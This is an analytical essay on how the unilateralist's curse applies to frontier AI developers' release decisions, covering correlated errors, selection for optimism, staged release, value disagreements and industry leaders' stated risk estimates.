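If the developers could talk, they would not need to guess at one another's signals, and a well-known theorem suggests that rational people who talk should end up with the same opinion. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people start from the same prior and their resulting probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. If developers' estimates of a step met these conditions, they would all be equal and no optimist would be left to act alone, though the shared estimate could still be wrong.

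Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start with the same prior, under which every possible bias is equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. One gets heads and estimates the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, while the other gets tails and estimates it at one third. When they exchange these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half.

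Reaching agreement is harder when neither person knows how much evidence the other has. If one person gets three heads in four tosses and the other gets one head in four, they again arrive at two thirds and one third, but each figure could also have come from a single toss. Each may at first give more weight to their own tosses, so they have to keep revising and exchanging their figures until they agree. Two developers would be in this position if they shared only their overall verdicts on a model and not the tests behind them.

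Two people can rationally disagree even when each knows the other's probability. In another of Aumann's examples, one person's probability is one half and the other's is one third, and the disagreement can persist because one of them is unsure whether the other knows their figure. They can make the figures common knowledge by telling each other what they think, but only if they trust each other. Commercial rivals may well suspect that a competitor's warning is meant to slow them down.

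The assumption of a common prior is even more doubtful. It reflects a view, which Aumann attributes to the economist John Harsanyi, that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree, but he added that they may suspect each other of systematic bias. Morris (1995, online 2008), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that preferences are personal but are reluctant to accept that probabilities can be too.

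*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) defends a version of the assumption. A person's prior comes from somewhere, such as upbringing, temperament or training. Hanson argues that people have no reason to trust their own prior over other people's unless they have reason to think the process that produced it tracked the truth better. A developer could not, for instance, justify its optimism by pointing out that it has always been optimistic. It would need grounds for thinking that whatever made it optimistic also made it more accurate.

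Even a shared prior may not be enough. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out that the usual argument supports only the claim that rational people reason from the same prior, not that they know what this prior is or that each knows the others know it.

### What a laboratory would have to know

Pivotal-actor reasoning requires no communication, but it requires a lot of information. The threshold of 1 for four actors is correct only if they all know how true values and errors are distributed, that the errors are independent, and that the others use the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually make the calculation, because human reasoning is limited and the value of a real step is seldom a single number that different actors could compare.

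A developer could still make a rough correction if it knew how many others were able to act, how good their information was and why they had not acted. The table shows how much these factors affect the chance that a step is good, given that one developer has a favourable signal and none of the others takes the step. The other developers are naive, and all signals are right 75 per cent of the time unless the table states otherwise.

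| Who else might take the step | Chance that the step is good |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% |
| One other developer | 50% |
| Two others | 25% |
| Four others | 4% |
| Four others, each with an even chance of being able to act | 44% |
| Four others, each with one chance in four of being able to act | 63% |
| Four others whose signals are right 60% of the time | 37% |
| The same four, if the developer's own signal is right 90% of the time | 64% |

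A developer cannot easily tell how many others could release a similar model, because companies do not disclose everything they can do. A developer that has just trained the most capable model may be the only one able to release anything like it. It can then infer nothing from its rivals' not having released such a model, because they could not have done so. Six months later, several rivals may have caught up, and their restraint would be evidence against release, but the two situations can look the same from outside those companies.

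The quality of the others' information matters just as much. A developer that has tested its model for months may reasonably give little weight to the judgment of a rival that has never had access to it. In the last row of the table, such a developer should go ahead even though four others hold back. But every developer would like to believe it is the best informed. Hanson's argument applies here too, so that belief needs support from something other than the developer's confidence in its own judgment.

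It is harder still to find out why a rival has not acted. It may have too few chips, or it may keep its weights secret to protect its income. Its restraint would then reveal little about the danger. Hendricks and colleagues describe the same difficulty among oil companies. The companies employed scouts who could see where rivals were surveying, but not which tracts the rivals had examined and rejected. Some companies even paid for surveys of tracts they had already rejected, to hide which ones they wanted. When the economists later studied the records, they could not reliably separate companies that had never been interested in a tract from those that had looked closely and been discouraged.

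Bostrom and colleagues point out that some actors cannot take a step only because they judged it a bad idea long before, and so never developed the means. If a company decided years ago not to build models with a certain dangerous ability, its judgment is evidence against releasing one now. A developer that counted only the rivals currently able to release such a model would miss that evidence, and its sample would be skewed towards developers who were optimistic from the start.

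A developer also has to know how the others reason. A naive rival holds back only if its own signal is unfavourable, so its restraint is strong evidence. A rival that uses pivotal-actor reasoning often holds back even when its signal is favourable, so its restraint is much weaker evidence. A developer that mistakes one kind of rival for the other will be too cautious or not cautious enough.

The correction also does little good if only one developer makes it. With five naive developers, the chance that at least one takes a harmful step is 76 per cent. If one of them decides to hold back regardless of its signal, the chance that at least one of the other four goes ahead is still 68 per cent.

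## Which assumptions of the model fail for frontier AI?

In the model, five naive actors take a step with V* = −1 about 58 per cent of the time. This figure depends on their errors being independent and averaging zero, and on the step having the same value whoever takes it. It also depends on the actors deciding yes or no once, all at the same time, and caring only about the common good. Frontier developers meet none of these conditions exactly, and some of the departures weaken the curse while others strengthen it.

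### Errors that developers share

AI developers learn from the same published research, use many of the same benchmarks and hire from the same small pool of specialists. A danger that escapes one company's tests may therefore escape everyone's. To model this, split each actor's error into a shared part and a part of its own:

error = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

Both parts follow a standard normal distribution, so a typical error is as large as before, and ρ is the correlation between any two actors' errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) uses the same construction to simulate panels of AI models. Once the shared part has some value z, the remaining errors are independent, so the earlier formula applies. The overall probability of a mistaken step is an average over all values of z:

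P = 1 − average of F((−V* − √ρ × z) / √(1 − ρ))^N

Suppose V* = −1 and ρ = 0.5. If the shared part is zero, all five actors hold back 66 per cent of the time. If it is +1, the whole industry leans towards optimism and all five hold back only 13 per cent of the time. If it is −1, they all hold back 96 per cent of the time. Averaged over every possible value of the shared part, all five hold back 59 per cent of the time, so at least one takes the harmful step about 41 per cent of the time. The table compares this with a majority vote among the same five.

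| Correlation between errors (ρ) | At least one of five favours the harmful step | A majority of the five favours it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 14% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

When the correlation is 1, the five actors all have the same estimate and behave like one actor. This removes the curse, but it also means that consulting the others no longer helps. Correlation also makes it more likely that all five will reject a good step. With a correlation of 0.5, they would all reject a step worth +1 about 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent with no correlation.

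Correlation damages group judgment more than it reduces the curse. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. When every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that this can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, the average opinion of five developers is as informative as that of 1.7 independent ones, and adding more developers can never raise this number above two.

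Correlated errors weaken the curse, but the probability of a mistaken step still approaches 100 per cent as the group grows, because part of each developer's error is independent of the others'. At the same correlation, five developers are as likely to produce a mistaken step as about three independent ones, and twenty as about six. With twenty, the probability is 65 per cent, compared with 97 per cent if their errors were independent.

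*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the same trade-off in hiring. If every firm accepts anyone who scores above a fixed bar, a candidate is more likely to be accepted somewhere when the firms use different algorithms. But different algorithms also contain more information, which the firms could use if they pooled the scores. In a simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model that each firm picked at random. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random rankings would have left out only 0.3 per cent. Some of this agreement must reflect real differences between the applicants, but the result shows that twenty firms deciding separately can give an applicant far fewer than twenty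 independent chances of acceptance.

### How correlated are developers' judgments?

Developers do not publish their estimates of what a release is worth, so the correlation between those estimates is hard to measure. The nearest evidence comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between human forecasters' errors. Developers probably have more in common than the members of a forecasting crowd, so the correlation between their errors could well be higher.

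Developers may also come to share more of each other's mistakes as they rely on AI models for advice and testing. Spiro put 568 questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all now several generations old, and found that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation arises because Spiro scores every model against the same yes-or-no outcome, so an event that surprises everyone counts as a shared error. Spiro found no clear sign that experienced human forecasters had picked up the models' mistakes after ChatGPT appeared, but the study was too small to detect a modest effect.

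Tests of AI judges also found correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on another test and found that, when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

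These correlations cannot be applied directly to the table above, which concerns errors in estimating a value. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that any such measurement depends on which models and questions it covers and on what counts as independence. When most models fail a question, they may share a flaw, or the question may be hard. Kohli tried to separate the two explanations and found that difficulty explained only about 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall on the main test.

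Shared errors make agreement among developers less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* simulates fourteen advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. They are all wrong together about once in twenty million cases if they are independent, but about once in 66 at a correlation of 0.5. Bostrom and colleagues note in their working paper that majority voting can tolerate some correlation, and in the table a majority of five remains better than a single actor until the correlation reaches 1, though its advantage shrinks quickly. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives an extreme example of twelve judges with similar training whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their opinions removes most of the random noise but little of the shared bias, so the panel looks consistent without being much more accurate than a single judge.

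### Selection for optimism

The basic model treats the actors as a fair sample of opinion, with as many pessimists as optimists. But a group that expected advanced AI to be disastrous may never have raised the money or bought the chips to build it. Bostrom and colleagues warn that this may skew a vote among only those able to act.

The skew could be large. Suppose that many organisations once considered developing the means to take a step with V* = −1, and only those with a positive estimate of its value went ahead. Years later, these developers judge the step again, and each one's new error has a correlation of 0.5 with its old one. Each would favour the step 39 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for an organisation chosen at random. If five such developers can act, and their errors are independent of one another's, the chance that at least one favours the step is 92 per cent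 instead of 58 per cent. A majority of the five would favour it 31 per cent of the time instead of 3 per cent, so a vote among them would be a much weaker remedy.

Five developers who chose to enter the field are more dangerous than five organisations drawn at random, because pessimists tended to stay out. But this self-selection does not make the world more dangerous than one in which every organisation could act, since the pessimists would occasionally have made mistakes too.

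Some evidence suggests that the people who stay in the field are not all optimists. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. But these surveys cover researchers in general, not the people who decide on releases. A person can expect disaster and still take part. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, an engineer may think that AI will probably kill everyone but that their own work barely changes the odds, while the job brings real pay and status.

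Entry may therefore select for people who believe that their own participation is harmless or helpful, whatever they think of AI as a whole. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which an actor that considers itself safer than its rival becomes more willing to move first as the harm from a catastrophe increases. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism differs from the one in Bostrom and colleagues' model, where the actor who takes a harmful step has underestimated the harm. In the 2025 model, the actor may fear the harm more than anyone else does, and moves first because it expects a worse outcome if its rival does.

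### Different versions of the same step

Two developers with equally capable models can release them in very different ways. One may keep the weights on its servers, filter dangerous requests and admit only selected users, while the other publishes everything. The first release could have a value of +0.5 and the second −1. A developer may be right that its own version is safer, and if so, a rival's restraint is weaker evidence against releasing it, because the rival was judging a different release.

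Differences between versions can weaken the case for holding back, but they also let the least careful developer do the most damage. The basic model assumes that everyone's estimates are equally accurate. If five developers consider a step with V* = −1 and all test it well, with a typical error of 0.5, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 11 per cent. If one of the five tests poorly and has a typical error of 2, the chance rises to 37 per cent, almost entirely because of that company. A company that tests poorly may well have weak safeguards too, so the version most likely to be released by mistake could also be worse than the others.

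The careful developers have little influence on this result, however good their judgment. Arbuzov calculates that a bidder who knows exactly what an item is worth wins only about one auction in 500 against nine bidders who don't, because all nine would have to underestimate the item.

A second release may also add to the harm of the first. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the outcome depends only on whether at least one actor takes the step. This assumption fits the publication of a secret, since a second magazine article about the hydrogen bomb would have revealed little that was new. It also roughly fits the publication of weights, if the later models are no more capable than the first. It fits hosted models less well, because each company brings in its own users and has its own safeguards.

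When each release adds to the harm, correlation between developers' errors does not reduce the expected harm. At V* = −1 each of five naive developers goes ahead 16 per cent of the time, so on average 0.8 of them do, whatever the correlation. Higher correlation makes it more likely that no developer goes ahead, but also that several do at once when the industry's shared judgment is wrong. When at least one developer errs, an average of 1.4 do so if their errors are independent, 1.9 if the correlation is 0.5, and all five if it is 1.

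### Entry, second thoughts and staged release

In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real actors are probably unsure how many others there are. For naive actors this uncertainty matters little. If three and seven developers are equally likely, the chance of a mistaken step at V* = −1 is 55 per cent, close to the 58 per cent for exactly five. A steady rise in the number of developers matters far more, and the spread of AI capabilities makes a rise likely, although companies can also fail or merge.

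A developer that holds back can reconsider the next month, but publishing a model's weights is irreversible. If five developers each judged a harmful step four times, with a fresh error every time, the chance that at least one of the twenty judgments was favourable would be 97 per cent, up from 58 per cent if each judged once. The real increase would be smaller, because only the part of the error that varies between occasions gives a developer a new chance to make a mistake. Arbuzov distinguishes this noise from a judge's lasting bias. Delay also leaves time for research. If that research halves the typical error before anyone acts, the chance of a mistake falls to 11 per cent. Whether waiting helps therefore depends on whether developers learn something in the meantime or only repeat the same judgment until it is favourable.

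Staged release can do more to weaken the curse, because a developer learns from the early stages. Suppose each of the five developers begins a limited release if its first estimate is positive. It then makes a second, independent estimate that is equally noisy, and proceeds to full release only if the average of the two is positive. At least one developer still begins a limited release of the harmful model 58 per cent of the time, but at least one proceeds to full release only 23 per cent of the time. Staged release requires a first stage that does little damage and that the developer can reverse. The second estimate must also contain new information, and it may not if the staff who recommended the release also interpret the results.

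The model also assumes that the harm follows as soon as one actor takes the step. Armstrong points out that society often has further checks. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually hand it on, even though other researchers might be more cautious. The drug must pass many stages of testing before it reaches patients. If a later check stopped half of all harmful steps, the chance that one got through would fall from 58 to 29 per cent.

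Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such checks are missing, as they were when companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. He names three danger signs: a small risk of extreme harm, weak regulation and new technology. He wrote in 2016 that future AI would have all three, though he did not think AI had them all at the time. He also observed that a large technology company can release a product to so many people at once that regulators may struggle to withdraw it if it becomes popular. A staged release gives outsiders more time to intervene, but a developer that publishes its model's weights removes most later checks.

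Nor do developers choose simultaneously. They watch one another, and one company's release can change what its rivals want to do.

### Private gain

A company may want revenue, investment or prestige as well as the common good, and these motives make it willing to act on a lower estimate of a step's value. If it values its private gain as much as half a unit of common good, its action threshold T falls from 0 to −0.5. This has the same effect as overestimating every step by half a unit, so the chance that at least one of five such companies takes a step with V* = −1 is again 84 per cent. Private losses, such as lawsuits or damage to a company's reputation, have the opposite effect. If each company expected a loss of the same size instead of a gain, the chance would be 29 per cent. Companies may also weigh benefits and harms differently, in which case there is no single V* for them all to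 estimate.

### What remains of the argument

The table lists each assumption and the effect when it fails. "Weaker" means a mistaken step becomes less likely than in the basic model, and "stronger" means it becomes more likely.

| Assumption | How frontier AI departs from it | Effect on the curse |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | Developers share research, benchmarks, staff and perhaps AI advisers | Weaker, but group judgment is also less reliable, and mistakes come in clusters |
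| Errors average zero | Those who expect disaster may never build the means to act | Stronger, unless worried people enter the field too |
| Estimates are equally accurate | Some developers test much more carefully than others | Stronger if even one developer is careless |
| The step is the same whoever takes it | Models, safeguards and forms of release differ | Either: a careful version may be worth releasing, but a careless one may do more harm |
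| Only the first release matters | Further releases may reach new users | Same chance of a first mistake, but more total harm |
| The number of actors is fixed | More developers catch up over time, and some leave | Stronger as the number grows |
| Each actor decides once | Developers can revisit a refusal but not the publication of weights | Stronger if only the noise changes, weaker if they learn |
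| The choice is yes or no | Developers can release a model in stages | Weaker if the early stages are safe and informative |
| Actors move simultaneously | Developers see and respond to one another's releases | Either, depending on how they respond |
| Nothing can stop the harm once someone acts | Regulators or the developer may intervene, except with open weights | Weaker where later checks work |
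| Actors care only about the common good | Companies gain and lose privately | Stronger if the gains exceed the losses |

The 58 per cent figure no longer holds when these assumptions fail, and there is too little evidence to replace it with another. Some of the effects may roughly cancel out. For example, if five developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5 and all five are too optimistic by half a unit, at least one of them takes a step with V* = −1 about 65 per cent of the time. A single such developer would do so 31 per cent of the time.

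A weaker result holds regardless of the developers' errors and motives. The chance that at least one developer takes a harmful step is at least as high as the chance that the developer most inclined to take it does so, and it is higher if another developer would sometimes go ahead when that one holds back. Adding a developer therefore cannot make a harmful step less likely unless its presence changes how the others behave or introduces a check that can stop them.

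## Do developers disagree about the risk or about what is worth risking?

Two developers may reach opposite decisions about the same release because one thinks a catastrophe is less likely than the other does, or because they agree on the probability but care differently about what they could gain and lose. The basic model covers only differing estimates, because it assumes that all the actors are estimating the same number, V*.

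Suppose three developers, A, B and C, agree that a release has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and will otherwise bring faster medicine. They measure everything in units of what faster medicine is worth to people alive today. Developer A counts only those people, and considers a catastrophe 10 times as bad as faster medicine is good. Developer B also counts the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent, so it considers the catastrophe 100 times as bad. Developer C agrees with B about this, but it also wants to stop a rival state from taking the lead in AI, which it values at 5 units. If p is the probability of catastrophe, each developer calculates

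expected value = (1 − p) × gain − p × loss

and goes ahead if the result is positive. This happens whenever p is below gain / (gain + loss).

| Developer | Gain if all goes well | Loss in a catastrophe | Expected value at 5% risk | Goes ahead if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (people alive today) | 1 | 10 | +0.45 | 9.1% |
| B (future generations too) | 1 | 100 | −4.05 | 1.0% |
| C (future generations and the rival state) | 6 | 100 | +0.70 | 5.7% |

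A and C go ahead and B holds back, although all three agree on every fact, including the risk. Sharing their test results would therefore not help. It would help A and a developer that had the same values but put the risk at 15 per cent, because those two would make the same decision once they had compared their data and agreed on a figure.

Evidence can lead even A and B to the same decision. If new tests put the risk at 0.5 per cent, all three developers would go ahead, and at 20 per cent none would. A and B make different decisions only when the risk lies between about 1 and 9 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people often still disagree about a project after a thorough briefing and joint discussion, and different values are one likely reason.

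### What happens to the model when values differ

In a note to their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues assume that all the actors "share a single utility function", meaning that they would rank all possible outcomes the same way. Without this assumption, each developer has its own true value for the step instead of a shared V*. That value is what the step would be worth by the developer's own standards if the developer knew all the facts, and the developer estimates it with some error.

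Suppose the true values for five developers are −2, −1.6, −1.1, −0.5 and +0.2, which average −1. The table compares them with five naive developers who share a V* of −1.

| Typical error | Chance that someone acts if all share V* = −1 | Chance that someone acts if values differ and average −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 71% |
| None | 0% | 100% |

Better information prevents the mistake when the developers want the same thing. When they want different things, the outcome depends on the developer that wants the step most, even if nobody has misjudged anything. With perfect information, the developer that values the step at +0.2 knows that it wants the step, so the step is certain to go ahead.

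Pivotal-actor reasoning also becomes less useful. If B holds back, A learns only that B puts the risk above 1 per cent. A would accept a risk of up to 9 per cent, so this gives it no reason to stop. A developer therefore learns little from the restraint of much more cautious rivals, and it needs to know their values to judge how much their restraint tells it about the risk.

It is also harder to say that such steps happen too often, because that depends on whose good counts. The step is bad if the five developers' values count equally, but it may be good if most of the people it affects agree with the developer at +0.2, even though the other four would hold back. Bostrom and colleagues define the common good as depending partly on the wellbeing of all people and other beings that matter morally. They deliberately leave open how to combine these interests and whether anything else counts.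 Two developers could therefore both sincerely aim at the common good but mean different things by it.

### The free-driver problem

*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) starts from differences in what countries want. Weitzman, a Harvard economist, considered the same earth-cooling particles as Bostrom and colleagues. Most climate policy suffers from free riders, who leave others to pay for cutting emissions. Cooling the planet with particles, however, is estimated to cost about $8 billion a year, which is cheap enough for one medium-sized economy to do it alone. Weitzman calls this a "free-driver" problem because the country that wants the most cooling sets the level for everyone.

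Armstrong treats the decision as a matter of estimates, as do Bostrom and colleagues, but in Weitzman's model each country knows what it wants. Bangladesh might want a lot of cooling because it fears flooding, while a colder country might want none. Armstrong expects international negotiations to help because governments would share information and estimates, but these two countries could share everything they know and still want different amounts of cooling.

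Suppose five countries of equal population want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of cooling. The country that wants 10 units provides them, and the others cannot easily remove the particles. Weitzman measures harm by adding up everyone's losses, which grow with the distance between the actual level and the one each person prefers. He suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, that each unit of excess cooling should count three times as much as a unit of missing cooling. By this standard the best level for the five countries is 1 unit, and 10 units causes almost seven times as much total loss.

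The best level of cooling depends on the weights given to too much and too little. If both are equally bad, the best level rises to 2 units, and if too little is three times as bad, it rises to 3. Ten units becomes the best level only if too little is at least four times as bad as too much. So people can disagree about the right weights and still agree that the keenest country has chosen too much cooling. Weitzman cautions, however, that the keenest country's level might still be better for the world than no cooling.

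Weitzman also proves that a vote can produce the best level in this model. With his suggested weights, any increase needs the support of three quarters of the voters. Four of the five countries would support going from 0 to 1 unit, but only three would support going from 1 to 2, so the level would stop at 1. The proof assumes that everyone's losses grow at the same rates, which Weitzman admits is a very strong assumption. For example, a flood in Bangladesh may be far worse than a slightly cool summer elsewhere.

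### Delay, extinction and AI successors

People who write about advanced AI differ in much the same way as the three developers above. Some stress the cost of delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building AI that far surpasses human abilities to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. This is the same Nick Bostrom who helped to name the unilateralist's curse. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, and supposes that such an AI could raise the average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If x is the risk that the AI immediately kills everyone, launching it now instead of never would lengthen the average life as long as

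(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If the AI added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 33 per cent. These limits compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research, a delay is often better, typically of months or a few years.

The calculation counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom adopts this view for the purposes of the paper and leaves an analysis that includes future generations to later work. He notes that his 2003 paper, which did include them, showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made human extinction less likely. He adds that among people alive today, the old, the sick and the poor have more reason than others to want an early launch.

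Matthew Barnett, a writer who favours faster AI development, disputes the argument of that 2003 paper in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). In his summary of the argument, humanity could spread through space and eventually number more than 10^23 people, so even a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth more than saving billions of lives through faster technology. Barnett replies that nobody can predict a policy's effects over such long periods. He would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to reduce it by one.

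These positions imply very different thresholds for accepting a delay. About 62 million people die each year, or nearly 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If AI would have prevented all those deaths, and only people alive today count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Both of Barnett's judgments are consistent with this threshold. If 10^23 future lives count equally, a reduction of less than one in a quadrillion would justify the same delay.

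Barnett also disagrees with many opponents about what human extinction would destroy. He writes that if AI systems killed everyone, it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but the systems would probably build their own civilisation and might spread through space in our place. He does not welcome this outcome, but he sees no reason to think silicon minds would matter less than biological ones. Someone who thinks such systems could have no experiences, or who cares specifically about the human species, would consider the loss far greater.

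People who agree on whose lives count may still disagree about how much risk to accept in return for wealth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises living standards by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year of use. If doubling someone's income is equally valuable however rich they are, society should use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, as many economic models assume, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent.

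Jones, an economist at Stanford, made up the annual risk to illustrate the trade-off. If it is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should not use the AI at all under either assumption about income. Society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth more, in multiples of annual consumption, than the growth rate divided by the annual risk. That ratio is 10 if the risk is 1 per cent and 5 if it is 2 per cent, and a year of life in the United States is worth about 6. So a small change in the estimated risk can settle a dispute that seemed to be about values. Jones also finds that people should accept larger risks if AI would lengthen their lives, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra income does.

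*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* concludes that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is criticising Bostrom's paper and another by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which he reads as taking the same side. Haggstrom appeals to his own survival as well as to future generations. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

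### Is it still a curse?

In May 2025 Barnett commented on the essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. He objected that AI companies push ahead because they put different values on growth and risk, and each follows the policy that looks best to it. Later in the discussion he called this an ordinary disagreement over facts and values, not a real unilateralist's curse.

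He is right about cases where developers differ only in their values. A developer that knows the facts and gets what it wants has not overestimated anything, so it has no reason to correct its estimate. Others may still object, but they have to argue that their interests should count, not that the developer has made a mistake.

The objection fails where the facts are uncertain. In his first comment, Barnett himself said the dispute was over "facts and forecasts", which is the kind of disagreement that produces the curse.

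Most real disputes are about both the risk and what is worth risking. Barnett gives little weight to the distant future, but he also thinks that extinction from AI is very unlikely and that delay would do little to prevent it. In the example of five developers with different values, only the one at +0.2 would go ahead if they all knew all the facts. With a typical error of 1, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one of the other four goes ahead by mistake.

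Some philosophers think moral questions have correct answers. If so, a developer's view about how much future generations matter is also an estimate that may be wrong, and the step may go ahead because the most permissive developer is mistaken about morality. But developers cannot settle moral questions by sharing test results.

### What would change their minds?

One way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart is to ask each side what evidence would change its decision. Bostrom and colleagues describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb possible. He decided to tell no one, but changed his mind when war broke out, because Germany was probably working on such a weapon. He later left the American bomb project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. His decisions followed his beliefs about Germany,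 so a colleague who disagreed with him could have tried to change those beliefs.

The same question helps sort the positions on AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, and Bostrom reports that they think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds it now. But they seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. Much of their opposition therefore appears to be about the facts, and convincing evidence of safety should weaken it. Barnett's trade-offs between years of delay and percentage points of risk are even more useful because they separate his values from his beliefs.

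It also helps to ask both sides what they would do if the risk were, say, 5 per cent. If they would make the same decision, their disagreement is about the risk. If they would still decide differently, as A and B would, they value the outcomes differently, and they may need to bargain or vote.

People's answers are not always reliable, because what they want can influence what they believe. Armstrong describes scientists who gave flu viruses new abilities and, when challenged, relied partly on reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. Others may present their interests as judgments about the common good. When the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks. Bostrom and colleagues note that some vetoes presumably reflect national interests and others a different view of what is good for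 everyone. A developer could make its reasons easier to judge by stating, before testing a model, which results would stop the release.

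## How far apart are developers' beliefs about catastrophe, and whose sets the pace?

Senior people at the leading AI developers have put the chance of a catastrophe as high as 25 per cent, while others in the field consider it remote. Anthropic is among the companies at the front, although its leaders have expressed some of the gravest fears. Under the simplest form of the unilateralist's curse, the least worried developer would set the pace. Money, computing power and a company's view of its own influence seem to affect the pace at least as much as its view of the danger.

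### What the leaders have said

The most precise estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at Anthropic. In September 2026 he wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints the post). City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that he considers the risk from current models low but fears superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

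A developer's estimate of the chance that superintelligence will kill everyone within ten years depends on how likely it is to appear in that time and how likely it would be to kill everyone if it did. Two developers can therefore give very different estimates while agreeing about how dangerous it would be to build. Suppose both think superintelligence would have a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone. If one thinks it is 80 per cent likely to arrive within the decade and the other thinks it is 20 per cent likely, their estimates for the decade are 20 and 5 per cent.

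Other leaders have been vaguer about what they fear. Asked about AI destroying humanity at an event in September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly" (Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025)). His answer could also cover disasters that people survive, and he gave no time span. Four months later he published a long essay on the dangers of AI in which he also distanced himself from "doomerism" (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026)).

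Elon Musk, who runs xAI (now SpaceXAI), has put his "p(doom)", or probability of doom, as high as 20 per cent. Some people use this term for human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Musk said in July 2025 that AI would most likely turn out well, and that if it did not, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Someone with that attitude may keep developing AI at a level of risk that would make another person stop.

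Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declined in July 2026 to put a number on the chance that AI would kill everyone. He thought it probably would not but did not rule it out, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic.

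Paul Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board and safety committee in September 2026. He expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and most people could then die (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). He also sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

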